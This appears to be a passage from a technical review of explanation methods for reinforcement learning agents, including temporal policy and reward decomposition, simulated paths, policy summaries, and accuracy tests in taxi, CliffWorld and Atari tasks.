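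Ruggeri and colleagues prove convergence for values in a table, one horizon at a time. F₁ converges because it averages observed outcomes, and once F_(h−1) has settled, F_h has a stable target. The proof removes a condition in the earlier theorem by De Asis and colleagues that would be hard to verify in practice, but, like the theorem for drQ, it still requires unlimited exploration of every action in every state. In their simulated taxi task, the predictors trained for 5 million steps with a random action one time in five, whereas the policy had trained for only 500,000. This much exploration is easy in a simulator, but a hospital would have no data on doses that no doctor has ever given, so a predictor could not explain why the agent rejected them.

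Once the fixed-horizon values are known, subtraction recovers the individual steps. F_(h+1) and F_h contain the same terms except for the last one, γ^h O_h, so:

O_h(s, a) = [F_(h+1)(s, a) − F_h(s, a)] / γ^h

When the drone goes down, F₃ is 1.85 and F₄ is 2.71. The difference is 0.86, and dividing it by 0.95³ gives 1, the reward for the coin the drone collects three steps after its first move.

The subtraction makes sense only if all horizons describe the same policy. De Asis and colleagues also give a version of their method for finding good actions, in which each horizon has its own best policy. Suppose the chest holds 4.5 points, so the drone goes up. The best total over the first four rewards is still 2.71, from three coins, while the best over the first five is 3.67, from the chest. Subtracting and dividing would give three single coins followed by 1.17 points, which matches neither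 route. The same error occurs in HRA, across reward components instead of horizons. TPD avoids it by taking *a′* from the policy being explained at every horizon.

Computing fixed-horizon values first may not be necessary. Ruggeri and colleagues claim that a direct method could not use data from another policy, because it would need whole trajectories collected under the policy itself. That is true of a method that waits h steps and records what happened. But O_h(s, a) is also the average of O_(h−1)(s′, a′) over the possible next states, so a predictor could learn it one step at a time from any policy's data. TRD already does this for discounted rewards with its shifted list. A TPD predictor built the same way would need neither the subtraction nor the division.

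### Kinds and times in one table

Ruggeri and colleagues show how to use event probabilities to split the value by both component and time. This requires a set of events where exactly one happens at each step and each event has a fixed reward. The expected reward at a step is then the sum of each event's probability times its reward.

Suppose a delivery drone pays 1 point for each ordinary move, loses 20 if it crashes and earns 10 when it delivers its parcel. A delivery or a crash ends the flight. For one possible action, the predictors give these probabilities:

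| Event | First move | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Crash | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Delivery | 0% | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Flight already over | 0% | 0% | 10% | 70% |

Multiplying by the rewards, without discounting, gives:

| Component | First move | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
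| Moves | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Crashes | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Deliveries | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | −1.0 | −2.9 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The right-hand column gives the component values, and the bottom row gives the expected reward at each step. Neither alone would show that all the danger comes one step after the first move. If the discount factor is below 1, each column is multiplied by γ^h before the rows are summed.

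The probabilities remain valid if the designer changes the rewards. Raising the crash penalty from 20 points to 100 lowers the total for this action from 4.8 to −3.2, and the engineer can calculate this without retraining any predictor. As with changed weights in ordinary reward decomposition, the new total still describes the old policy. Each event must also have a fixed reward, which can be awkward to arrange. If the penalty for a crash depends on speed, the user has to define separate events for slow and fast crashes, or predict the penalty itself and give up the probabilities.

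The published version of TRD shows only the bottom row of the reward table. Towers proposes giving the network a separate list for each reward component and training every entry in each list, so that the agent's own estimates would fill in the rest of the table.

### How far ahead the list should reach

Both methods require someone to choose a horizon, and with the discount factors that designers usually prefer, much of the value may lie beyond it. An agent that earns one point at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. The first 40 steps supply 33 of these points and all later steps supply 67. Towers and colleagues used this discount factor and N = 40 for their examples. With these settings, TRD would put 67% of this agent's value into the remainder, and TPD with the same horizon would omit that 67%. If rewards lie between −1 and 1,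 the part that TPD omits is at most γ^H / (1 − γ), where H is the horizon.

A lower discount factor reduces the share beyond the horizon, but it creates a problem for the division by γ^h. At a factor of 0.9 and step 30, γ^h is only 0.042, so dividing by it multiplies any error by about 24. If F₃₀ is 0.01 too low and F₃₁ is 0.01 too high, the probability of an event at step 30 comes out wrong by 0.47. For a factor of 0.95, both problems are moderate:

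| Discount factor | Value beyond the first 30 steps | Error multiplier at step 30 | Value beyond the first 40 steps | Error multiplier at step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74% | 1.4 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 4.7 | 13% | 7.8 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 24 | 1.5% | 68 |

For a constant stream of rewards, the missing share is γ^H and the error multiplier at step H is 1 / γ^H, so reducing one always increases the other. A horizon that leaves out 5% of the value multiplies errors at step H by 20, whatever the discount factor.

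But this trade-off applies only if the predictors use the agent's discount factor. They don't have to, because a sum over a fixed number of steps stays finite without discounting. Ruggeri and colleagues trained their taxi policy with a factor of 0.99 but set the factor to 1 for the predictors, with a horizon of 30, so division did not amplify errors in their experiments. An engineer can apply the agent's discount factor to the finished table. Subtraction can still produce impossible probabilities. If the predictors estimate that an event will happen 3.43 times in the first 20 steps and 3.40 times in the first 21, the probability for the 21st step is −3%.

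Longer horizons require more computation because the basic fixed-horizon rule makes one update per horizon after every move. De Asis and colleagues describe a rule that reduces this computation by learning only every n-th horizon. For 36 steps and n = 6, it needs 11 operations per move instead of 36, but an explanation could then show only blocks of six steps, much like a TRD list with w = 6. Grouping steps also shrinks TRD's remainder. In the constant-reward example, 40 entries of five steps each would reduce it from 67% of the value to 13%.

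TRD is less informative when rewards are rare. With N = 3, the drone's list for going up is 0, 0, 0, 3.26, which shows hardly more than the Q-value did. Towers names this as TRD's main limitation. He considers raising N to about 100 but expects noise in the many near-zero entries to obscure the few that matter. He proposes instead that a network could learn how the value accumulates over an unlimited time. For now, if an agent's only reward is for a patient's survival after several weeks, almost all of the value would fall in the remainder. TPD can be more useful here because a user can ask about intermediate events that carry no reward, such as a fall in blood pressure.

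### Splitting by future state

An older approach splits the value by where the agent will go. Yau and colleagues train a "belief map" alongside the Q-values. For each action the agent could take now, the map holds the expected discounted number of times the agent will take each action in each state. On the drone's way down, the first move has a weight of 1, and the moves that collect coins have weights of 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. Multiplying each weight by the reward for that move and adding the results gives the Q-value, 3.52.

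The map learns from the same moves as the Q-values, with the same learning rate and the same next actions. Yau and colleagues prove that if both start at zero and rewards depend only on the state and the action, they agree after every update, even early in training when the Q-values are still wrong. The map therefore shows which visits an estimate rests on, including mistaken ones. The proof does not apply to deep networks, because their training starts from random weights rather than from zero. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead investigators to attribute an incorrect intention to an agent and, in extreme cases, to hold the wrong party accountable for an accident.

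The map does not preserve the order of events. A weight of 0.81 could mean a certain visit in four steps or an 86% chance of a visit in the next one, and in the taxi task the outward and return journeys overlap. The maps also grow quickly. For cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Yau and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into only 162 cells, but their map network still needed 648 outputs, compared with two for the Q-network. They recommend the method for small problems that are easy to draw, and suggest that larger ones could use human concepts in place of raw states. For example, a later pin on a knight might explain a chess program's move.

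Adding up a TPD event's discounted probabilities over all steps gives the expected discounted number of times it will happen, which is an entry in a coarser belief map. In 2023, Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi proposed another split, based on the importance of future states. A year later, Towers and colleagues observed that nobody had shown either kind of state split to work in complex environments.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020), by Lin, Lam and Fern, also lets users define the outcomes that matter to them. As Ruggeri and colleagues describe it, one part of the agent predicts the discounted sum of each outcome, and another part calculates the Q-value from these predictions. The explanation therefore uses the same quantities as the agent's decision, whereas TPD's predictors have no influence on the action. However, the discounted sums don't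 show when the outcomes are expected to occur. If the second part does more than add up its inputs, subtracting one action's predictions from another's also no longer shows which outcome made the difference.

### Events that may or may not coincide

Suppose a TPD explanation for a delivery drone gives a 50% chance of a navigation failure at step 3 and a 50% chance of flying over a crowd at step 4. The two events might always happen in the same flight, so that in half of all flights a drone without navigation is above people. Or they might never happen in the same flight, perhaps because the failure sends the drone down a different street. The probabilities in the table are identical in both cases, and the Q-value is too, unless the designer has attached a separate penalty to the combination.

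Adding up an event's probabilities over several steps gives the chance that it happens at all if it can happen only once. For example, if a crash ends the flight and has a 10% chance at each of five steps, the chance of a crash is exactly 50%. A near miss can recur, so with the same probabilities, the chance of at least one is anywhere between 10% and 50%.

Towers and colleagues interpret an expected reward spread over several steps as a sign that the agent is unsure of the timing. This is sensible in Space Invaders, where the agent can hit an alien only every few steps, but the list of expected rewards alone does not support it. Four neighboring entries of 0.25 could mean one certain reward at an uncertain time, four independent 25% chances of a reward, or a 25% chance of getting all four rewards. The probability of getting nothing is 0% in the first case, 32% in the second and 75% in the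 third.

Putting the numbers into words can make this worse. Towers had GPT-4o summarize TRD lists in one sentence for non-technical readers and instructed it to treat expected rewards in the game Breakout as probabilities of breaking a brick. For one screen, the highest entry in the list was 0.27, but the summary predicted a broken brick in three steps "with a high level of confidence".

A user who suspects a dangerous combination of events can ask about it directly. An outcome function in TPD takes only one transition at a time as input, so the state needs an extra marker that records whether navigation has failed. "Over a crowd after a failure" then becomes an event with its own probability at each step. This works well for known hazards, but someone has to think of the combination first.

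If engineers have a simulator that can restart from any state, it is simpler to run the policy a thousand times after each action and keep the complete runs. This would estimate every probability to within about three percentage points and also show how often the failure and the crowd coincide. Ruggeri and colleagues designed TPD, which neither needs nor produces complete runs, for cases without a known model of the environment. They point out that small errors in a learned simulator add up over a long run.

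Both Towers and Ruggeri and colleagues suggest predicting a full probability distribution for each step instead of an average. This would distinguish a guaranteed reward of one point from a 10% chance of ten points. But separate distributions for steps 3 and 4 would not show whether the drone loses its navigation on the same flights that take it over the crowd.

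## Showing the agent's expected path or strategy

A single simulated flight would show whether the drone lost its navigation before it flew over the crowd, because its events all belong to the same run. Several temporal explanations therefore show a course of events without decomposing the value. Some present one likely path for the agent or a recording of a similar moment. Others summarize the agent's strategy from many runs.

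### The most likely path

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, wanted agents to answer questions about whole routes. In their example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up. Comparing two Q-values can't answer this, because the foil (the alternative being compared) would be a single action rather than a route.

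The method first turns the user's question into a second policy, the foil policy:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the agent's learned Q-values, and Q_I adds a bonus for the actions the user named. The reward behind this bonus is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where *d* is the distance from the present state and the designer chooses σ. At a distance of σ, 37% of the reward remains, and at 2σ only 2%. The simulated agent therefore makes the detour the user asked about and then gradually returns to its own policy.

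The bonus has to be large enough to overcome the agent's preference for its own route. The published formula bases it on the difference in immediate reward between the two actions, which is zero if both lead to plain tiles. Anyone implementing the method would probably have to use the difference in Q-values instead.

A transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, then simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, moving to the most likely next state each time. Classifiers translate the two paths into terms a user would recognise, such as "next to a wall" or "in a trap", and the explanation lists what happens on the agent's path but not on the other one. This comparison treats the paths as sets, so it loses the order and number of events in the simulation. If both routes cross the forest, the explanation omits the forest, even when one route crosses it once and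 the other five times.

It isn't clear that showing people only the differences between two policies is better than describing one policy completely. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared the two approaches. Complete descriptions generally worked better when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Contrastive explanations also take effort to follow, because the reader has to keep the other policy in mind.

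Ruggeri and colleagues object that the method needs a fully known model of the environment. That overstates the requirement, since van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned transition model, although a learned model introduces errors of its own. Towers also objects that every new question requires training another foil policy.

The other objection, that the method ignores all but the most likely future, is more serious for safety. Suppose a drone has a 10% chance of crashing at each step. Over ten steps, it crashes in 65% of flights. But the most likely single path is still the one without a crash, at 35%, because the crashes are spread over ten paths, each with a probability of at most 10%. The explanation would therefore show the operator a safe flight.

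Moving to the most likely next state at each step doesn't guarantee the most likely path. If the wind is light 60% of the time and light wind leads to three equally likely paths, each of those paths has a probability of 20%. If the wind is strong the other 40% of the time and always leads to the same emergency landing, that path has a probability of 40%, but the simulation would never show it because it always chooses light wind. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a Markov chain, a map of all the states with the probabilities of moving between them, could replace the single path, but they don't work out how to explain one to a user.

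### Paths from a learned world model

A world model is a network that learns to predict what the environment will do next, given the current state and an action. Some agents learn one to practise in, and an engineer can use the same network to simulate actions the agent did not take. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a system that learns a world model alongside the policy and uses it to predict how a path continues without new observations.

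In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) show users how the environment would have had to differ for the agent to act as they wanted. Suppose a household robot walks past the stove when its owner wanted it to stop there. The owner can probably already imagine what would have happened if it had stopped, which a forward simulation could show, but doesn't know what the kitchen would have had to look like for the robot to stop. Singh and colleagues train a reverse world model on the agent's stored experience in backward order. Given a later state and the action that led to it, the model predicts the earlier state as an image. An owner who can't retrain the robot could still use this to rearrange the kitchen.

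They tested the pictures with 70 people and a simulated robot that makes coffee from fictional ingredients. In each scenario, somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to identify the change from 16 possible answers. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and snapshots of the run. However, each agent had trained in one unchanging layout, because the experiment required agents that would fail easily. The reverse model was therefore trained on little besides that layout. Since the comparison group got no picture of it, a photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much as the generated pictures.

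The reverse model predicts a likely earlier state, but the policy would not necessarily choose the action in that state, particularly if the stored experience includes exploratory moves. An engineer can check whether it would by feeding the generated state back to the policy.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that both models depend on what the agent encountered in training, and that world models tend not to retain dynamics that are irrelevant to the policy. This makes contrastive questions harder to answer, because they are often about actions that the agent stopped taking early in training.

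Investigators often ask a narrower question: what would have happened *on that day* if the agent had acted differently? Suppose a gust grounded the drone on its way down, and an investigator asks whether going up would have saved it. An ordinary world model would simulate the upward flight in newly sampled weather, but answering the question requires keeping the same gust. *World Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that counterfactual reasoning requires reconstructing the hidden causes of what was observed, as well as predicting forward.

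In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to alter an observed path while keeping the randomness the same. They found these models easier to learn than ordinary world models when the environment's own course is harder to predict than the effect of the action. They separated the effect of an action from luck to improve training, but an accident report has to separate the two as well.

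Errors in any of these models grow along the path, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If a model adds 1 cm of error to the drone's predicted position at each step, the prediction is off by 40 cm after 40 steps. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%, the prediction is off by 4.4 m, which could put the drone on the wrong side of a wall. The simulated path doesn't show that its later steps are less reliable.

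Ruggeri and colleagues also object that a limited number of simulated paths covers only part of the range of possible futures. This seems a smaller problem than an inaccurate model, because an engineer can simulate more paths, but doing so won't correct a model that puts the wall in the wrong place.

### A similar moment from the past

The dataset similarity explanation, which Towers developed for Atari agents, uses recordings instead of simulation. It searches the agent's past for a moment that resembles the present one and shows a video of what happened next. It needs no model of the environment and no human labels.

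In his first version, the record holds 60,000 observations and the action the agent took after each. A function called an embedding turns each observation into a short list of numbers, based on the activity in the agent's network. The method finds the recorded observation whose numbers are closest to those of the present one and plays the 50 frames that follow it, which last five seconds. It then excludes the neighbouring frames and searches again to show the user a second possible continuation.

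Everything in the video really happened, so errors don't build up over its length. The weak point is how closely the start of the recording matches the current situation. Towers assumes that a fixed agent behaves similarly in similar situations, which is reasonable if the situations are similar in the right respects. But the search returns the closest recording however distant it is, so even an unprecedented emergency would produce a video. The user couldn't tell how poor the match was unless the designer also displayed the distance.

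Because the search measures similarity with the agent's own network, it can miss differences that the agent hasn't learned to recognize. If a car's network has never learned to respond to pedestrians, it may represent a street with a pedestrian and an empty street almost identically. The search could then match the two and show the car driving on safely. The video would correctly show that the car will keep driving, but not that it might hit the pedestrian. Similarly, recordings from before somebody emptied the treasure chest would show the drone collecting treasure that is no longer there.

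Recordings of similar past moments are less useful when outcomes depend on chance, even if the match is perfect. If a gust grounds one flight in ten, there is an 81% chance that neither of two independently chosen recordings will show it. The search also compares observations but not actions, so the agent in the video may do something other than what the user wants explained. Restricting the search to moments with the same action would fix this. Searching by action would also allow a contrastive explanation if the record contains similar moments in which the agent took the other action, though there may be very few of these if the agent is well trained.

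### From action sequences to strategies

People usually describe behaviour as whole activities, such as making tea, rather than frame by frame. Towers tried to describe agents' behaviour in the same way. He used an existing clustering algorithm to divide an agent's play into skills, meaning repeated sequences of actions with a common purpose, and then showed an example of the skill the agent was currently performing. An extended version adds a person's description of each skill and a network showing how often one skill follows another.

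He also checked whether examples of the same skill resembled each other. For the game Breakout, he labelled some episodes by hand with three skills: waiting, moving left to hit the ball and moving right to hit it. He then scored how closely the action sequences of pairs of examples matched, from 0 to 1. Examples of the same hand-labelled skill scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on average, and examples of different skills no more than 0.41. The algorithm's skills did not show this pattern. Examples of its first skill matched examples of its second (0.64) better than they matched each other (0.60), and some skills lasted a single action while others lasted hundreds. The students in his survey still rated explanations built on such skills above saliency maps.

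*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the play of several agents that control four tanks in the strategy game StarCraft II. A memory network stores the tanks' joint actions and merges similar events and episodes, with a setting for how similar they must be. A retrieval step then groups the actions by time interval, keeps the significant ones and removes repeats.

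The table for one winning episode of 254 steps has 26 entries. The tanks move mostly north and east for 56 steps, attack four enemies one after another over the next 20, and then travel on towards a target. Wai and colleagues describe such sequences as high-level strategies, but the table contains only compass directions and numbered attacks, so readers have to supply a name such as "clear the enemies, then advance" themselves.

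A policy summary covers the whole policy by selecting a few short clips from many runs. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out, it scores the importance of each state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

While the agent runs in simulation, the method keeps the states with the highest importance scores, along with the moments before and after them. A new state replaces the lowest-scoring state in the summary if its own score is higher. This tends to fill the summary with near-copies of one situation, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps the one with the higher score. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) adapted this variant to agents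 with deep networks, and Septon and colleagues added bars to the clips to show the component values.

Ranking decisions by importance score can leave important ones out of a summary. If the drone on the grid can only go down or up from the start, the importance of that choice is 3.52 − 3.26 = 0.26. Any square where a wrong move loses a point would rank higher, so a short summary would probably omit the one decision that determines the route. The score also depends on the agent's own estimates. If the agent driving a car doesn't recognise a pedestrian as a hazard, it will give braking and driving on similar values, and the summary would omit the scene that an inspector most needs to see.

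The selection also hides how often the selected moments occur. A viewer who watches five near misses can't tell whether they came from five hours of driving or five hundred. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that summaries of two agents can look alike even if the agents differ greatly in ability, because both may act similarly in the most important states. An inspector could add a random sample of ordinary moments, which would be duller to watch but would better show the agent's usual behaviour.

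### What makes a pattern a strategy

People readily see purpose in behaviour. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites research suggesting that they infer others' beliefs and desires by working backwards from actions to the goals that would make them sensible. This works well enough between people, but an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value may contain nothing that corresponds to the inferred goal. Towers accepts that the goals in his skill explanations were added by humans rather than learned by the agent.

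Observers also misidentify the agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), people who watched dataset similarity videos picked the right goal out of four 53% of the time, and had the most trouble with goals that produce overlapping behaviour.

A strategy label can easily overstate what an agent has learned, as the StarCraft episode shows. "Clear the enemies, then advance" fits the sequence, but it would also fit tanks that shoot whatever comes into range and had enemies on their route. A separate controller partly determined that route by guiding the tanks through eight strategic points. Someone who read the table as the strategy of the tanks' learned policy would be crediting the policy with the controller's work.

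A label deserves some trust if it predicts behaviour in situations that weren't used to choose it. An engineer could test this by placing the target where the tanks can reach it without meeting anyone. If they still went out of their way to attack first, the label would have helped her predict something she couldn't have learned from the original sequence, but if they drove straight to the target, she should drop the label.

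Even a label that passes this test describes only behaviour. To claim that the agents represent the strategy, she would have to find a signal inside their networks that tracks the two phases, change it, and see the tanks switch from attacking to advancing. Neither Wai and colleagues nor Towers reports such an experiment. An investigator would need one to write that the agents *intended* to attack first, but an operator who only needs to know what the tanks will do next would not, provided the conditions stay close to those tested.

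### One future or all of them

The delivery drone from the previous section has three possible futures: a prompt delivery (60%), a later delivery (30%) and a crash (10%). The most likely path shows only the prompt delivery. TPD's table of probabilities includes the crash, as does a split of the value by component and time.

For the navigation failure and the crowd, a single path has the advantage because it shows whether the two events coincide, though only for one flight. If the events are independent and each has a 50% chance, they coincide in a quarter of all flights, but someone who watches one flight in which they coincide may well assume that they usually do.

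One compromise is to show several paths with their frequencies. For the delivery drone, three paths marked 60%, 30% and 10% show everything in the table and also the order of events. This stops working for longer tasks, because two possibilities at each of 40 steps make about a trillion paths. Somebody then has to group the paths, and grouping them by outcome ("delivered", "crashed") would put the flight that passed over a crowd without navigation with the other successful deliveries.

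## Tests against known true values

A table of probabilities and a set of simulated paths can both look convincing when the estimates behind them are wrong. In a small simulated environment, researchers can check, because they know the exact probability of every result of every move. They can then calculate the true values by a method called dynamic programming. For an expected future outcome (EFO), it starts with the average outcome of the move itself, O₀(s, a), and adds one step at a time:

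O_h(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) O_(h−1)(s′, π(s′))

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state *s′*, and π(s′) is the action the policy takes there.

### Exact component values in CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues chose CliffWorld, the grid where their HRA agent got stuck below the treasure, partly because it was small enough for them to calculate the true values. At each stage of training, they calculated the true component values of the agent's current policy and measured their average absolute difference from the learned values. If they had used the optimal policy's values instead, an agent with a bad policy would have failed the test even if its learned values were accurate for that policy. The deep versions of drQ and drSARSA came close to zero deviation. HRA deviated widely, so its component values were inaccurate even for its own flawed policy.

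drSARSA did better than one might expect. The exploration rate never fell below 10%, so its component values should include the cost of random steps off a cliff, which the greedy policy in the test never takes. Perhaps the average was too coarse to show an error that mostly affects the squares next to the cliffs.

Each reward component in this test had a linear network rather than a deep one. Its only input was the agent's square, so every combination of square and action had its own adjustable weight. This is close to a table, the case that the convergence theorem for drQ already covers. The same paper also used networks with a hidden layer of 64 units to land a simulated spacecraft. Those drQ and drSARSA agents consistently landed safely, but safe landings are only weak evidence that their component values were accurate.

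### Average and worst errors in the taxi task

Ruggeri and colleagues tested temporal policy decomposition (TPD) on a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and reach a destination before its fuel runs out. On each move, the taxi burns one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. They ran the policy for 10,000 episodes and, in every state it encountered, compared the predicted probabilities for all actions with the true ones. They repeated the evaluation in 10 independent runs.

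The table below gives the errors in percentage points. The typical error is the square root of the published mean squared error, and the largest error is the average of each run's largest error over the 10 runs.

| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 1.4 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 44.0 |
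| Pickup | 1.0 | 17.8 | 1.0 | 20.9 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 22.8 | 1.3 | 20.5 |
| Failure (no fuel) | 0.2 | 16.8 | 0.3 | 33.6 |
| Traffic | 1.6 | 28.0 | 1.6 | 47.7 |
| Movement | 2.2 | 28.0 | 2.4 | 77.7 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are "reliable and trustworthy". The typical errors support this conclusion, but the largest ones don't. For failure after a chosen action, the largest error is nearly 90 times the typical one.

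The average errors are so low partly because most of the true probabilities are close to zero. Each explanation covers 30 steps, but a taxi picks up its passenger only once and usually doesn't run out of fuel. Suppose the true chance of failure is 5% in one entry out of 1,000 and zero in the rest. A predictor that always predicted 0% would miss every danger, but its mean squared error would be 0.0000025, lower than the 0.00000375 that Ruggeri and colleagues report for failure after chosen actions.

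However, a small average error limits how common large errors can be. For failure after a chosen action, at most about one entry in 7,500 can be wrong by 16.8 points. If each of these entries were in a different explanation, one explanation in 250 would be affected. By the same calculation, up to one explanation in 34 could contain an error of 77.7 points for movement after other actions. The real figures may be much lower, but the published numbers don't show how many large errors there were or in which states they occurred. Large errors probably cluster in unusual states, where the predictors had the least training and an operator would most need their predictions.

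The effect of an error also depends on the event. Running out of fuel carries a 100-point penalty, so an error of 33.6 percentage points in its probability changes the expected reward by 33.6 points. That is more than the rewards for pickup (10) and drop-off (20) combined. In a contrastive explanation, one such error could make a rejected action look better than the chosen one.

### Errors that understate the danger

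Ruggeri and colleagues observed that the errors were mainly underestimates, which they attribute to the predictors all starting at zero. With their learning rate of 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. After ten updates, the predicted probability of an event that is certain to happen on the next move would be only 65%. Predictions for later steps lag further behind because they learn from earlier predictions that are also too low.

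Underestimating the chance of a pickup only makes the forecast pessimistic, but underestimating the chance of a failure makes the journey look safer than it is. If the true chance of running out of fuel at some step were 50%, an underestimate of 16.8 points would show it as 33%. Any probability missing from the six events goes into a seventh category, which Ruggeri and colleagues calculated by subtraction and labelled "terminated/unknown". A user could easily read this as the chance that the journey is already over, when part of it is the chance of a failure that the estimates missed.

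The error for traffic is one of the largest, but it does not fit the pattern. Only one move in ten gets stuck, so the true probability of traffic at any step is at most 10%. An error of 28 points must therefore be an overestimate, unless the predictor gave a negative probability. This means an engineer couldn't repair the table by raising every probability by the same amount. One likely cause of the error is the fixed learning rate. The convergence theorem requires learning rates that shrink, but with a fixed rate of 0.1, the estimates never stop reacting to the last few moves. If an event has a 10% chance of happening on the next move, its estimate would keep fluctuating by about 7 points however long training continued.

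### What this kind of test proves

The taxi test shows that TPD can learn mostly accurate probabilities in a small environment after a lot of exploration, but not that the method will work in a hospital or on a road. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic programming needs known transition probabilities and does not scale to large or continuous problems. Anyone who can calculate the true values could show those to users directly, without the predictors.

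Without the true values, an engineer can still compare predictions with what happens. If the predictor gives a 10% chance of a crash five steps later on 1,000 occasions, a crash should follow in about 100 of them. This is practical in a simulator, but outside one it requires real crashes. The comparison can also hide errors that cancel out, for instance if half of those occasions really had a 2% chance and the other half 18%. To test predictions for rejected actions, someone would have to take those actions on purpose. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest adding confidence intervals to the predictions, which would at least show users which ones are uncertain.

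Accurate predictions may also be of little use. *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020) argues that a model with higher estimated accuracy doesn't necessarily help an agent learn its main task. The same seems true when a person uses the predictions. A predictor could forecast the taxi's movements almost perfectly without helping the owner judge whether the taxi will run out of fuel.

### Retrained agents in Atari games

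For temporal reward decomposition (TRD), Towers and colleagues compared retrained Atari agents with the agents that had taught them. The retrained agents scored slightly higher in all three games, although these figures come from a single training seed:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained TRD agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

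Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. Part of the slowdown came from querying the teacher at every update, which is unnecessary after training. Towers and colleagues also varied the number of predicted steps, N, from 5 to 25 and found no loss of performance. They used N = 40 for their example explanations, which is above the range they tested.

These results answer a practical objection to TRD, that an agent might have to play worse to explain itself. They don't validate the predictions for individual steps, because the agent's choices depend only on the totals. Suppose the drone on the grid learned the list 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.52 for going down, as if all four coins were at the end of the route. It would still go down and collect the same four points, but the timing of every coin in its explanation would be wrong.

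Towers and colleagues also found that the retrained agents' Q-values were close to their teachers', and matched best when each entry in the list covered a single step. But Q-values are totals too, so comparing them also can't show whether the individual entries are right. And because the teacher's Q-values are only estimates, a retrained agent's Q-values can match them closely and still be wrong for the game.

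Some of the published lists show signs of error. In an example from Towers, GPT-4o's summary of a Breakout list includes an expected reward of 1.03, which would mean a 103% chance of breaking a brick. The excess is small, but a correct prediction cannot exceed 1 when rewards are clipped.

Towers told GPT-4o to ignore entries close to zero because he considered them noise from models he had not trained extensively. This could remove a large part of the explanation. In one Space Invaders example, GPT-4o described a peak of 0.8 followed by values around 0.02 to 0.03. Over the remaining 37 or so steps, these small values add up to about 0.9, more than the peak. They could be noise, or the agent could expect to hit another alien without being able to tell when.

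A direct test would be to restart the game from the same screen many times, let the agent play on, and average the reward at each step. This would work for Atari because an emulator can save and restore a game. It would show whether the list predicts what the retrained agent will earn. Explaining the original agent also requires knowing whether the two agents behave alike.

### Whose expectations the numbers describe

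A TRD list describes the rewards the retrained agent expects, so it explains the deployed agent only if the retrained agent has replaced the original. In Ms. Pac-Man, the retrained agent scored 13% more than the original, which may make it a welcome replacement but also suggests that it plays somewhat differently.

Reward decomposition raises the same problem when the agent uses neural networks. Splitting the reward can then change what the agent learns from the same experience, so it may choose differently from an agent trained without the split. A company that has already approved an ordinary agent therefore can't use a decomposed agent's component values to explain the ordinary agent's choices. It would have to approve and deploy the decomposed agent, or explain the approved agent in some other way.

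TPD's separate predictors can be right about what the deployed agent will do next without showing what it expected when it chose.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of robot policies that write out their reasoning before they act, distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, which an observer can judge from recorded reasoning and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the reasoning help produce the action. To check mechanistic faithfulness, researchers have to change the reasoning and see what happens to the action. TPD can only be behaviorally faithful, because changing its predictions would never change what the taxi does. In a TRD agent, raising one entry raises the total and can change the action. But moving half a point from one entry to another changes the explanation without changing the decision, so the timing shown in the list has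 no separate effect on the choice.

### Fidelity without known true values

Other recent work measures fidelity without calculating true values. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticizes the lack of systematic criteria for explainability that don't depend on users' opinions. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove whatever an explanation marks as critical, such as pixels or states, and measure how much worse the agent performs. This test can show that a region of the screen matters to the agent, but not that the agent will earn a reward in 12 steps.

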